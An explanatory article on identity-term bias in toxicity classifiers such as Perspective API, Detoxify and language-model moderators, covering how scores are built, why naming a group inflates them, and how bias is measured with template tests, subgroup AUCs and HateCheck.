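# Identity-term bias in toxicity classifiers and the case for aggregate reporting in studies of online hate

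## What does a toxicity classifier measure, and who relies on its scores?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels a text by how abusive it is. News sites and game companies use them to sort comments for their moderators. Social scientists use them to measure hostility in collections of posts too large for anyone to read, and companies that build language models use them to clean training text and to grade what the models write. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which the Google unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026.

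Toxicity classifiers often give harmless text a higher score when it contains an identity term, a word that names a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Identity-term bias is the shift that such a word causes in a classifier's score or error rate. A moderator who notices this bias can overrule the classifier, but a researcher who averages a million scores and then compares groups of people mostly can't see it. Some researchers therefore publish only totals and make no claims about particular users or identity groups. Whether that caution makes sense depends first on what the scores mean.

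### From text to score to label

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews and published documentation to work out how Jigsaw built Perspective. Jigsaw had crowd workers rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. A neural network then learned which words and combinations of words go with each label. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1.

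According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" is supposed to mean that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The score therefore expresses how likely people are to find a comment toxic, not how severe it is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

Even reading a score as a likelihood is questionable. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum, and that a score does not track how far annotators agree. The likelihood also depends on who judges the comment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 participants and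 found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

Somebody has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a label. The news comment system Coral sets it at 0.8 by default, and researchers often use 0.7. The choice can change a message's label. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, gives sample scores from Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. A personal insult scored 0.84, a demand to put some people in prison 0.51, and a call to boycott a company 0.10. The prison message would be labeled toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

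Any threshold produces two kinds of error. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, so the prevalence (the true share of abusive texts) is 10%.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

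The true positive rate is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, here 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Harmless texts are so numerous that even this low rate makes 39% of all flags wrong. Researchers often summarize performance with F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are right. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.65 in this table.

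A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors it makes. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) trained the open model LLaVA-1.6 to detect hateful memes, and it classified 73% of memes correctly. It flagged few memes, missing 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model that they prompted without special training, classified 80% correctly, missing 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagging 22% of the harmless ones. Human labellers marked about 35% of the memes as hateful. At those error rates, the first model would flag roughly 9% of the memes and the second roughly 43%.

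### Toxicity, incivility and hate speech

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Incivility, a term from political communication research, is narrower and refers to a rude or dismissive tone. Hate speech is an attack on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. An obscene rant about a referee is uncivil and probably toxic, but it isn't hate speech. A courteous essay arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote is hate speech, but a classifier trained on rudeness may well give it a low toxicity score.

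Herrmann and colleagues had three annotators label 2,030 memes from a standard test set, once for incivility (rude tone) and once for intolerance, their term for content that attacks groups or pluralism. About 31% were both, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, 6% were intolerant but civil, and the remaining half were neither. A perfect detector of rude tone, if used to detect intolerance, would therefore wrongly flag about three in ten of the memes it flagged and miss about one in six of the intolerant ones. The test set was deliberately curated, so the proportions on a real platform could be quite different.

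Jigsaw's definition ties toxicity to readers leaving, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. The definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, whereas the instructions to the crowd workers required either one, so the network learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read.

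*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (2023) compares 23 papers and finds that the definitions of these terms overlap heavily. It also finds that "incivility", the usual word in social science, hardly appears in the computational literature. A political scientist who measures incivility with a toxicity classifier is therefore relying on a tool from a field that mostly doesn't use the concept.

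Toxicity scores have performed poorly in tests as measures of related concepts. Hartmann and colleagues report a study by Gervais, Dye and Chin that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.60 for toxicity scores used to detect stigma. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen stigmatising text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so random guessing gives 0.50. The labels from off-the-shelf hate speech classifiers had no significant association with stigma. A tool validated for one of these concepts needs new validation before anyone uses it for another.

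Using toxicity scores to measure a related concept is sometimes easier to defend. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) uses Perspective to measure incivility because it studies people withdrawing from conversations, which is what Jigsaw's definition of toxicity describes. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that toxic posts drive people away, which is in doubt.

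A study of 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress is a harder case. SPSP's summary, *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, reports that incivility rose across the political spectrum, most of all among liberal Democrats. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that use a toxicity score for a different concept without saying so. This criticism seems a little harsh, since the study defined incivility as language that observers find rude or disrespectful, which is close to half of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The F1 of 0.33 is a more serious problem because it comes from the same kind of tweet.

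Using two instruments helps because disagreement between them exposes a validity problem, although agreement doesn't prove that either is valid. The Parler study measured hate speech with a dictionary of slurs and toxicity with Detoxify, and reported them as different things. Motte, who also studied congressional tweets, compared Perspective's scores with those of a language model given a written definition of political incivility that excluded respectful criticism.

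### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The group's early models treated a comment as a bag of words, ignoring grammar. Later versions represented each word by the words that usually appear near it in large bodies of text. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) described a rebuilt model that reads text byte by byte, with no fixed vocabulary, and so adapts more easily to new languages. Perspective now covers 18 languages. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change.

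Jigsaw's Perspective API was free, accepted raw text, and answered within about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw announced that the API was handling 500 million requests a day by 2021. The New York Times used it to find comments likely to pass manual review. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on its scores, and a human moderator heard appeals. FACEIT's use seems to conflict with Jigsaw's guidance, which according to Rieder and Skop advises against fully automated moderation and against judging the character of users.

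Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives three reasons for the closure: AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and Jigsaw wants to work on other things. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and offers no help with migration.

Researchers will feel the loss more than most. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, added some papers by following citations, and ended with 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

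| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline against which to compare other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading or probing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text before training a language model | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

Perspective was the measuring instrument in 140 of the 241 papers, so its errors directly affected their findings or products. The split between categories is approximate because one person assigned the labels, mostly from snippets of each paper, and a language model's labels, used as a check, matched on the type of use only 80% of the time. The total probably understates Jigsaw's influence, since the search excluded many papers that used Jigsaw's training data but not its API.

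Two of the categories interact when a developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished model. The filter deletes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, so the model never learns from it, and a grade from Perspective cannot reveal the gap. Researchers still score models with Perspective despite the criticism. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to score text from open models by Google, Meta and Mistral, while noting its known biases across languages.

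### What is replacing it

Detoxify, which covers seven languages, is the most used open alternative. Anyone can keep a copy, so its users don't depend on a vendor to keep a service running. But it was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Moderation endpoints are the closest commercial substitute for Perspective. OpenAI's is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Researchers access it through a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change during a study. Hartmann and colleagues think it creates the same dependence that Perspective did.

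Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models specialised for moderation, with weights that anyone can download. They read a written policy along with the text and judge whether the text violates it. A general language model can do much the same with a suitable prompt. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used a general model because Perspective's scores express the likelihood of toxicity rather than its severity. GPT-4.1-nano did better in the trial, but the study used a small Gemma model because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much.

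Prompting seems to be a real improvement on the definition problem, since a researcher who wants to measure hate speech can describe it in the prompt. But each study may then use its own definition, and readers can't compare two studies without seeing both prompts. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a clear definition of what it measures and a numbered version that doesn't change. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to allow comparison with older work.

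### Whose toxicity, and at what level

The scores from these tools do not identify whom a comment attacks or who wrote it. Suppose a deaf woman who is neither gay nor an immigrant writes that her gay neighbours are lovely and that immigrants should be thrown out of the country. The comment mentions both groups but attacks only immigrants. Perspective receives no information about the author, and its toxicity score does not show which words raised it. A researcher who averages the scores of all comments containing "gay" will include this one, and may then report the average as a measure of abuse against gay people, or even of abuse by them.

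The people a text mentions, the people it attacks and the people who wrote it are different groups, and a study needs separate evidence for each. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) studied whether toxicity on X during the 2024 US election came from partisans talking among themselves or attacking the other side. They could not determine this from Perspective scores, so they used a language model, checked against human judgments, to classify the politics of both posts and users.

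A finding can then appear at any of four levels:

- The post: this comment is toxic.
- The user: this account writes hateful posts. The evidence is usually a count or an average over the account's posts.
- The identity group: one group writes or receives more abuse than another. This is a group-level claim.
- The whole corpus: 4% of the comments on this site in March were toxic.

Aggregate reporting means publishing totals or averages over many texts, with no claim about any one author. It excludes results for individual users and allows results for a whole corpus, but researchers disagree about whether it allows results for identity groups. The level of reporting matters because scattered errors that barely change an average over a million posts can determine the result for a single user, and errors that fall mainly on one group can create an apparent difference between groups where none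 exists. A wrong claim about a user or a group also amounts to an accusation, while a wrong total only misinforms readers.

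## Why does naming an identity raise a toxicity score?

People who post abuse often name the group they are attacking, and the comments in a classifier's training set contain few harmless uses of the same names. The classifier therefore learns to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Careless raters, keyword sampling and pretraining can make this worse, but it would happen without them.

The effect was obvious in early versions of Perspective. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores from August 2017, when "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a black man" 0.80 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. Vasserman's Jigsaw slides, *Conversation—AI*, give a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", above Coral's default threshold. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test of 198 phrases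 in English, French and German. Phrases containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to count as toxic than the same phrases with other descriptions.

### How a classifier learns the word

Suppose that 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, and that an identity term occurs in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.2% of the others. These figures are illustrative. Out of 100,000 comments, 10,000 are toxic, and 300 of those contain the term. Of the 90,000 harmless comments, 180 contain it. So 300 of the 480 comments with the term are toxic, and seeing the term alone raises the probability of toxicity from 10% to 62.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

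P(toxic | term) = (0.03 × 0.10) / (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.90) = 0.003 / 0.0048 = 0.625

The term is rare in both toxic and harmless comments. It is strong evidence of toxicity only because it is 15 times as common in the toxic ones. If 2,700 of the harmless comments contained it instead of 180, it would not be evidence of toxicity.

Other words in a comment can outweigh the term, but to bring the probability back to 10%, together they must be 15 times as likely to appear in a harmless comment as in a toxic one. A long comment about school bus routes may well contain enough such words, but a comment whose only other words are "I am a" does not.

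Training does little to discourage the shortcut. It adjusts the network to reduce its errors over the whole training set, and a network that labeled every comment containing the identity term as toxic would be wrong about only 180 comments in 100,000. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that machine learning systems will often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

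*UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as a pairing of a label and an attribute in which the attribute changes the label's probability. The term in the example qualifies because the two probabilities differ (62.5% and 10%). But the word "idiot" would also qualify, and a toxicity classifier ought to use it, so the definition needs a separate judgment about which attributes are irrelevant. For identity terms that judgment is fairly easy, because replacing one group's name with another's in a harmless sentence should leave it harmless. Yet *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

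Classifiers also apply the association in settings where it doesn't hold. On a forum for gay parents, almost every use of "gay" is harmless, but a classifier trained on text from elsewhere still links the word to toxicity. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes the same problem for individuals as well as groups, with the names of people who often come up in negative contexts.

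### Dixon and colleagues' diagnosis

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw gave the first full account of the mechanism in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Their early classifiers, trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, they listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in the data overall. The last column below combines those frequencies with the 9.6% of comments in their test set that raters had called toxic, and is rough because the published frequencies are heavily rounded.

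| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A training set of 127,820 comments contained roughly 370 toxic uses of "gay" and 270 harmless ones, close to the figures in the worked example. "Bisexual" appeared in only about 40 comments, too few for a network to learn much about how people use the word.

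Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, which can take account of neighbouring words. They argue that it ignored this context because its training data contained too few harmless examples to penalise it for doing so. Length made the problem worse, since toxic comments tend to be short and "I am a gay man" is very short. Their best evidence that too few harmless examples caused the bias comes from an experiment. Adding harmless Wikipedia text that contained the over-represented terms made false positive rates more equal across terms, while adding the same amount of random Wikipedia text did not.

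Google's training material for developers describes two checks by the Jigsaw team. The team first checked that the raters' labels were accurate. After users complained about false positives, it looked again and found that most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labeled toxic. A network trained on such a sample can learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity, even if every label is right. Jigsaw's Conversation AI group makes the same point with an extreme case. If every comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack, a model trained on those comments will probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic, however representative the raters are.

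Google's "most" is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia counts. Dixon and colleagues published frequencies for 13 terms, and "gay" is the only one for which more than half of the comments containing it were toxic. Google may have been describing a different training set, since Perspective was also trained on comments from outside Wikipedia.

The skew doesn't need to be that large. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, studied Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles that Jigsaw also used. In that archive, 14.9% of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. The classifiers they trained on this data flagged harmless comments two to three times as often when the comments mentioned an identity. Some of that gap may come from the subject matter rather than the words, because people probably write more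 heatedly about religion and race than about many other subjects.

The Wikipedia counts also can't explain the order of the 2017 scores. "Black" was barely more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, yet "I am a black man" scored far higher than "I am a gay man". Perspective also didn't simply add up evidence word by word. Adding "gay" to "I am a man" raised its score from 0.20 to 0.57. Shifting the odds by the same factor would have raised "I am a black man" from 0.80 to about 0.95, but "I am a gay black man" scored 0.82. Word counts in one corpus therefore explain why there was a bias at all, especially for "gay", but something else must have shaped the individual scores.

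### What raters and sampling add

Borkan and colleagues write that the bias could come from the people who post comments, the people who label them, or the method of selecting comments for labelling.

The choice of raters matters because outsiders to a group often judge comments about it differently from members. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 annotators in the US rated 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post got six ratings, half from members of the group concerned and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders rated posts as toxic more often. In posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, outsiders were especially likely to see harm that members did not. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A language model wrote the posts, so real comments might produce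 more or less disagreement.

In the worked example, if raters wrongly labelled a third of the 180 harmless uses as toxic, the share of comments with the term that are labelled toxic would rise from 62.5% to 75%. An audit like Jigsaw's might miss such errors, since an auditor from outside the group could make the same mistake as the original rater.

Perspective's raters saw no surrounding conversation, and neither did the crowd workers who labelled Civil Comments, as Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, notes. Several teams have tested what happens when raters see more:

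- *Graphically Speaking* (2025) summarises a study of 8,000 tweets in which the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% once annotators saw the earlier messages in the thread.
- *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) had annotators relabel 10,000 posts from Civil Comments with the preceding post in view, and they too found fewer toxic.
- Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, got the opposite result with two sets of 10,000 comments. Annotators called 0.6% toxic without context and 1.5% with it.
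- *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that labels changed for 12% of tweets. On closer inspection, context had no particular importance in 31% of the cases, so part of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

Hiding the conversation clearly makes labels less reliable, but these totals don't show that it makes posts with identity terms in particular more likely to be labelled toxic. The ModelCitizens data are more relevant. When Suvarna and colleagues added conversations written by a language model to the posts, the labels moved towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people and towards harmless for posts about the other five groups. Missing context could therefore bias labels against some groups and in favour of others.

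The speaker's identity can matter as much as the preceding context. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes annotators who were told not to infer the speaker's identity. They could not settle whether one speaker's use of a form of the n-word was an insult or a reclaimed slur.

Abuse is rare, so a researcher who samples comments at random will label mostly harmless ones. Keyword sampling, which collects comments that contain slurs, finds abuse much faster, but it misses comments without slurs, such as a remark about a gay neighbour's garden. Suppose, in the worked example, that slurs appear in 150 of the 300 toxic comments with the term and in 10 of the 180 harmless ones. A dataset collected by searching for slurs would contain only those 160 comments, and 94% of them would be toxic.

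There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. Two of the corpora Yue uses consist of conversations that researchers found by searching for hate keywords. Human labellers found hate speech in 24% of the Reddit comments and 43% of those from the social network Gab, whereas raters called 7.6% of the news comments toxic. The platforms and definitions differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the keywords.

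The choice of site can have a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, trained classifiers on four datasets, one of them from a white supremacist forum, where neutral remarks about Muslims or Jews are presumably scarce. A trained model can retain the associations between keywords and labels in its data, and *idSCD* (2026) proposes using these associations to infer which datasets the model was trained on.

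### Associations from pretraining

In the 2010s, developers often built classifiers using word vectors, which are representations of words learned from large bodies of text. Perspective used them too. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a classifier can apply what it learns about one word to another that hardly appears in its own training set. Developers then have to label much less text, but the classifier also picks up any associations with a group that were present in the text used to learn the vectors.

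ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) reported that two popular sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, placed terms for Black people, Mexicans and Islam among negative words. The post attributed Perspective's scores to this, but its author later corrected the claim that Perspective was built on word2vec. The correction does not affect the general point about vectors. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) studied how gender bias in word vectors carries over into classifiers that assign people to occupations.

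Language models also learn to associate whole topics with hostility. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged as toxic contained no offensive term. To look for the cause, they took short comments that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had wrongly flagged and asked each model to imagine who had written them and in what situation. They then measured which topics were more prominent in the imagined scene than in the comment. Politics and conspiracy theories stood out more for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly cleared ones, and the models brought in women more than men. Adding a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged it, which suggests that the associations affect the verdict.

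By contrast, the models tended to play down racial topics in the scenes they generated, possibly because their developers had trained them to avoid racial assumptions. So a classifier does not simply acquire every prejudice on the web through pretraining.

### Why reading the context helps only partly

A classifier that treats a comment as a bag of words cannot distinguish a self-description from an attack that uses the same words. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and the models that followed it compute each word's representation from the words around it, so "gay" is represented differently next to "film festival" than next to an insult. Pretraining on huge amounts of text also exposes these models to many harmless uses of the word.

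But a model that can use context may still rely on identity terms when that shortcut improves its predictions on the training data. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which BERT gave too much weight to identity terms and neglected the surrounding words. Their own BERT classifiers wrongly flagged a plain statement that men and women are segregated in mosques.

Short comments are a problem for any model. In the worked example, a perfectly calibrated classifier given only the identity term should output a 62.5% probability of toxicity, because that is the correct probability for its training set. Improving the model's ability to interpret language can't solve this, because a short comment contains so little text. Solving it requires different data or information about where the comment comes from.

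Recent tests suggest that the old form of the bias has become much weaker. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four current language models sentences that were identical except for which of seven groups they named. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. But because every sentence named a group, this comparison can't detect a rise in scores shared by all seven. Associations can also lower scores. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, and tended to explain them as personal dislike.

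Smaller and more specialised models look worse. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents, but Gemma-2-9B did not. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models with a simple blocklist of sexual words and found agreement beyond chance of 0.25 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Some of that overlap must be real sexual content, but two annotators who read a sample of sentences, chosen to include many disagreements, would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged.

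Even a strong model that sees the whole comment can rely too heavily on a single word. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments that human raters had called non-toxic. It flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. "You" isn't an identity term, but the error is similar, presumably because insults usually address somebody. Deeper replies address people more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth. Showing Haiku the parent comment did not fix the error, and the false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

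## How is identity-term bias measured, and how large is it now?

The four language models that Wang and Song tested treat harmless sentences about different groups much alike, but small classifiers have improved less. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on news comments. In 20–24% of comparisons, it scored a harmless comment about Black or gay people as more toxic than a toxic comment that named no group.

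Wang and Song used invented sentences, while Surana used real comments. Each method can miss bias that the other would find.

### Swapping the identity term

In a template test, a researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "I am a ___ teacher", fills the gap with different identity terms and runs the classifier on each version. Only the term changes, so any difference in score must come from the term. Dixon and colleagues built a test set of about 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic.

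They summarised the results with the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all identity terms t

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, and FPR(t) is the rate on sentences containing the term t. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless sentences for each of three terms, and a classifier wrongly flags 30 with "gay", 12 with "Muslim" and 3 with "deaf". The overall rate is 15%, so the gaps are 15, 3 and 12 percentage points, which add up to a false positive equality difference of 0.30. A similar formula for false negatives uses the share of toxic sentences the classifier misses.

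The measure depends on the threshold and grows with the number of terms, so values from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same threshold and the same number of terms. It also doesn't show the direction of each gap. And it can be zero, a perfect result, for a badly biased classifier. This would happen if the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the sentences for each of the three terms but never flagged a harmless sentence that named no group.

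Bias measured by comparing scores does not depend on a threshold. *When to Invoke* (2026) gives an example in which the same sentence scores 0.88, 0.69 or 0.78 depending on the group it names. A threshold of 0.5 would label all three versions toxic, but a researcher who averaged the scores would still find a difference between the groups.

A template test covers only the terms that somebody thought to include. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) instead looked for terms in a classifier's actual errors. They trained a simple model on human-labelled tweets to predict which ones Twitter's own abuse classifier had wrongly flagged, then examined the 350 words that best predicted a false positive. Many were on Jigsaw's existing list of identity terms, but "woman", "Islam" and "POC" were not. The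 350 also included reclaimed slurs, political labels, and places such as Ethiopia and Palestine. These words are good candidates for the next template test, though they may not have caused the errors themselves, since tweets about Palestine probably differ from other tweets in many ways.

### Ranking real comments

To test a classifier on real comments, researchers take comments that people have already labelled and compare its performance on those that mention a group with its performance on the rest. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments for this purpose and had raters mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. Raters can recognise references to a group, such as "same-sex marriage", that a search for identity terms would miss.

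Borkan and colleagues measured how well a classifier ranks comments, because its users choose different thresholds. They calculated three versions of AUC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. In the formulas below, ">" means "scores higher than", and the background is every comment that doesn't mention the group.

- **Subgroup AUC** = P(toxic comment about the group > harmless comment about the group). A low value means that the classifier is bad at telling abuse from harmless text when a comment mentions the group.
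- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) = P(toxic background comment > harmless comment about the group). A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore abuse elsewhere, so many thresholds will produce false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) = P(toxic comment about the group > harmless background comment). A low value means that abusive comments about the group often score below harmless comments elsewhere, so many thresholds will miss them.

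Here is an invented example with twelve comments:

| Comments | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Toxic, mention the group | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 |
| Harmless, mention the group | 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Toxic, background | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 |
| Harmless, background | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 |

Subgroup AUC is 1, because every toxic comment about the group scores higher than every harmless one. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0.67, because only six of the nine pairs are in the right order. The toxic background comment at 0.55 scores below two of the harmless comments about the group, and the one at 0.70 scores below one of them. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every background comment correctly but wrongly flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. Raising it to 0.78 removes those false positives but misses two of the three toxic background comments.

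These measures can miss a shift in scores that is too small to change the ranking. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless comments about the group with those of harmless background comments. It is 0 when neither set tends to score higher, and 0.5 when comments about the group always score higher. In one of their simulations, BPSN AUC was 0.99, close to perfect, while the average equality gap was 0.42. A moderator could find a good threshold for that classifier, but a researcher comparing average scores between groups would find a false difference.

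Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective. In the first version, BPSN AUC on template sentences was 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay". A value of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In a later version that Jigsaw had trained to reduce the bias, these values rose to 0.91 and 0.84. But on real comments, the improvement was mostly confined to short ones, and both versions showed more bias than they had on templates.

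Surana repeated this kind of test in 2026 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its AUC on all comments was 0.94, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.76 for comments about Black people, 0.78 for white people, 0.80 for gay and lesbian people and 0.82 for Muslims. For Christians it was 0.91. BNSP AUC was about 0.95 or higher wherever there were enough toxic comments to calculate it, so the main problem was that comments about these groups scored too high. The low BPSN AUC for white people shows that the bias isn't confined to minorities.

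Surana also found that the classifier's probabilities were less accurate for comments about each identity group than for comments that mentioned no group. The average error was about 0.01 for comments that mentioned no group and 0.14 for comments about Jewish people. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the 0.14 figure, because only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people and this measure of error tends to come out too high in small samples.

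Unlike templates, real comments about one group may be angrier or more ambiguous than those about another, even when all of them are harmless. A perfectly even-handed classifier will then make more errors on the angrier or more ambiguous comments. Errors in the human labels can also look like classifier errors. Results also do not reliably carry over from one kind of text to another. *HateBench* (2025) found that a detector's performance for the same group could differ between human-written and machine-written text.

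### HateCheck and its first results

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the template test to many other weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. They collected 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate, and kept 29. Eighteen of these use hateful sentences, including threats, dehumanising claims and hate with disguised spelling. The other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

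Most templates have a version for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If more than one disagreed with a sentence's intended label, the team dropped every sentence made from that template. That left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful.

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT classifiers that they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly.

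| Sentences | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Positive statements naming a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

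Perspective wrongly flagged almost half of the sentences that praised a group and nearly all of the sentences that rejected hatred of a group. SiftNinja avoided these mistakes because it flagged very little, but it also missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

The BERT classifiers' accuracy varied widely between groups. The first classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69–74% for each of the other groups. The second classified 52% correctly for women and 37% for disabled people, but 74% for gay people. Perspective got about 80% right for every group, but it flagged too many sentences about all of them. Its accuracy was only slightly above the 77% that a program would get by flagging every sentence, since 325 of the 421 sentences about each group in this comparison are hateful.

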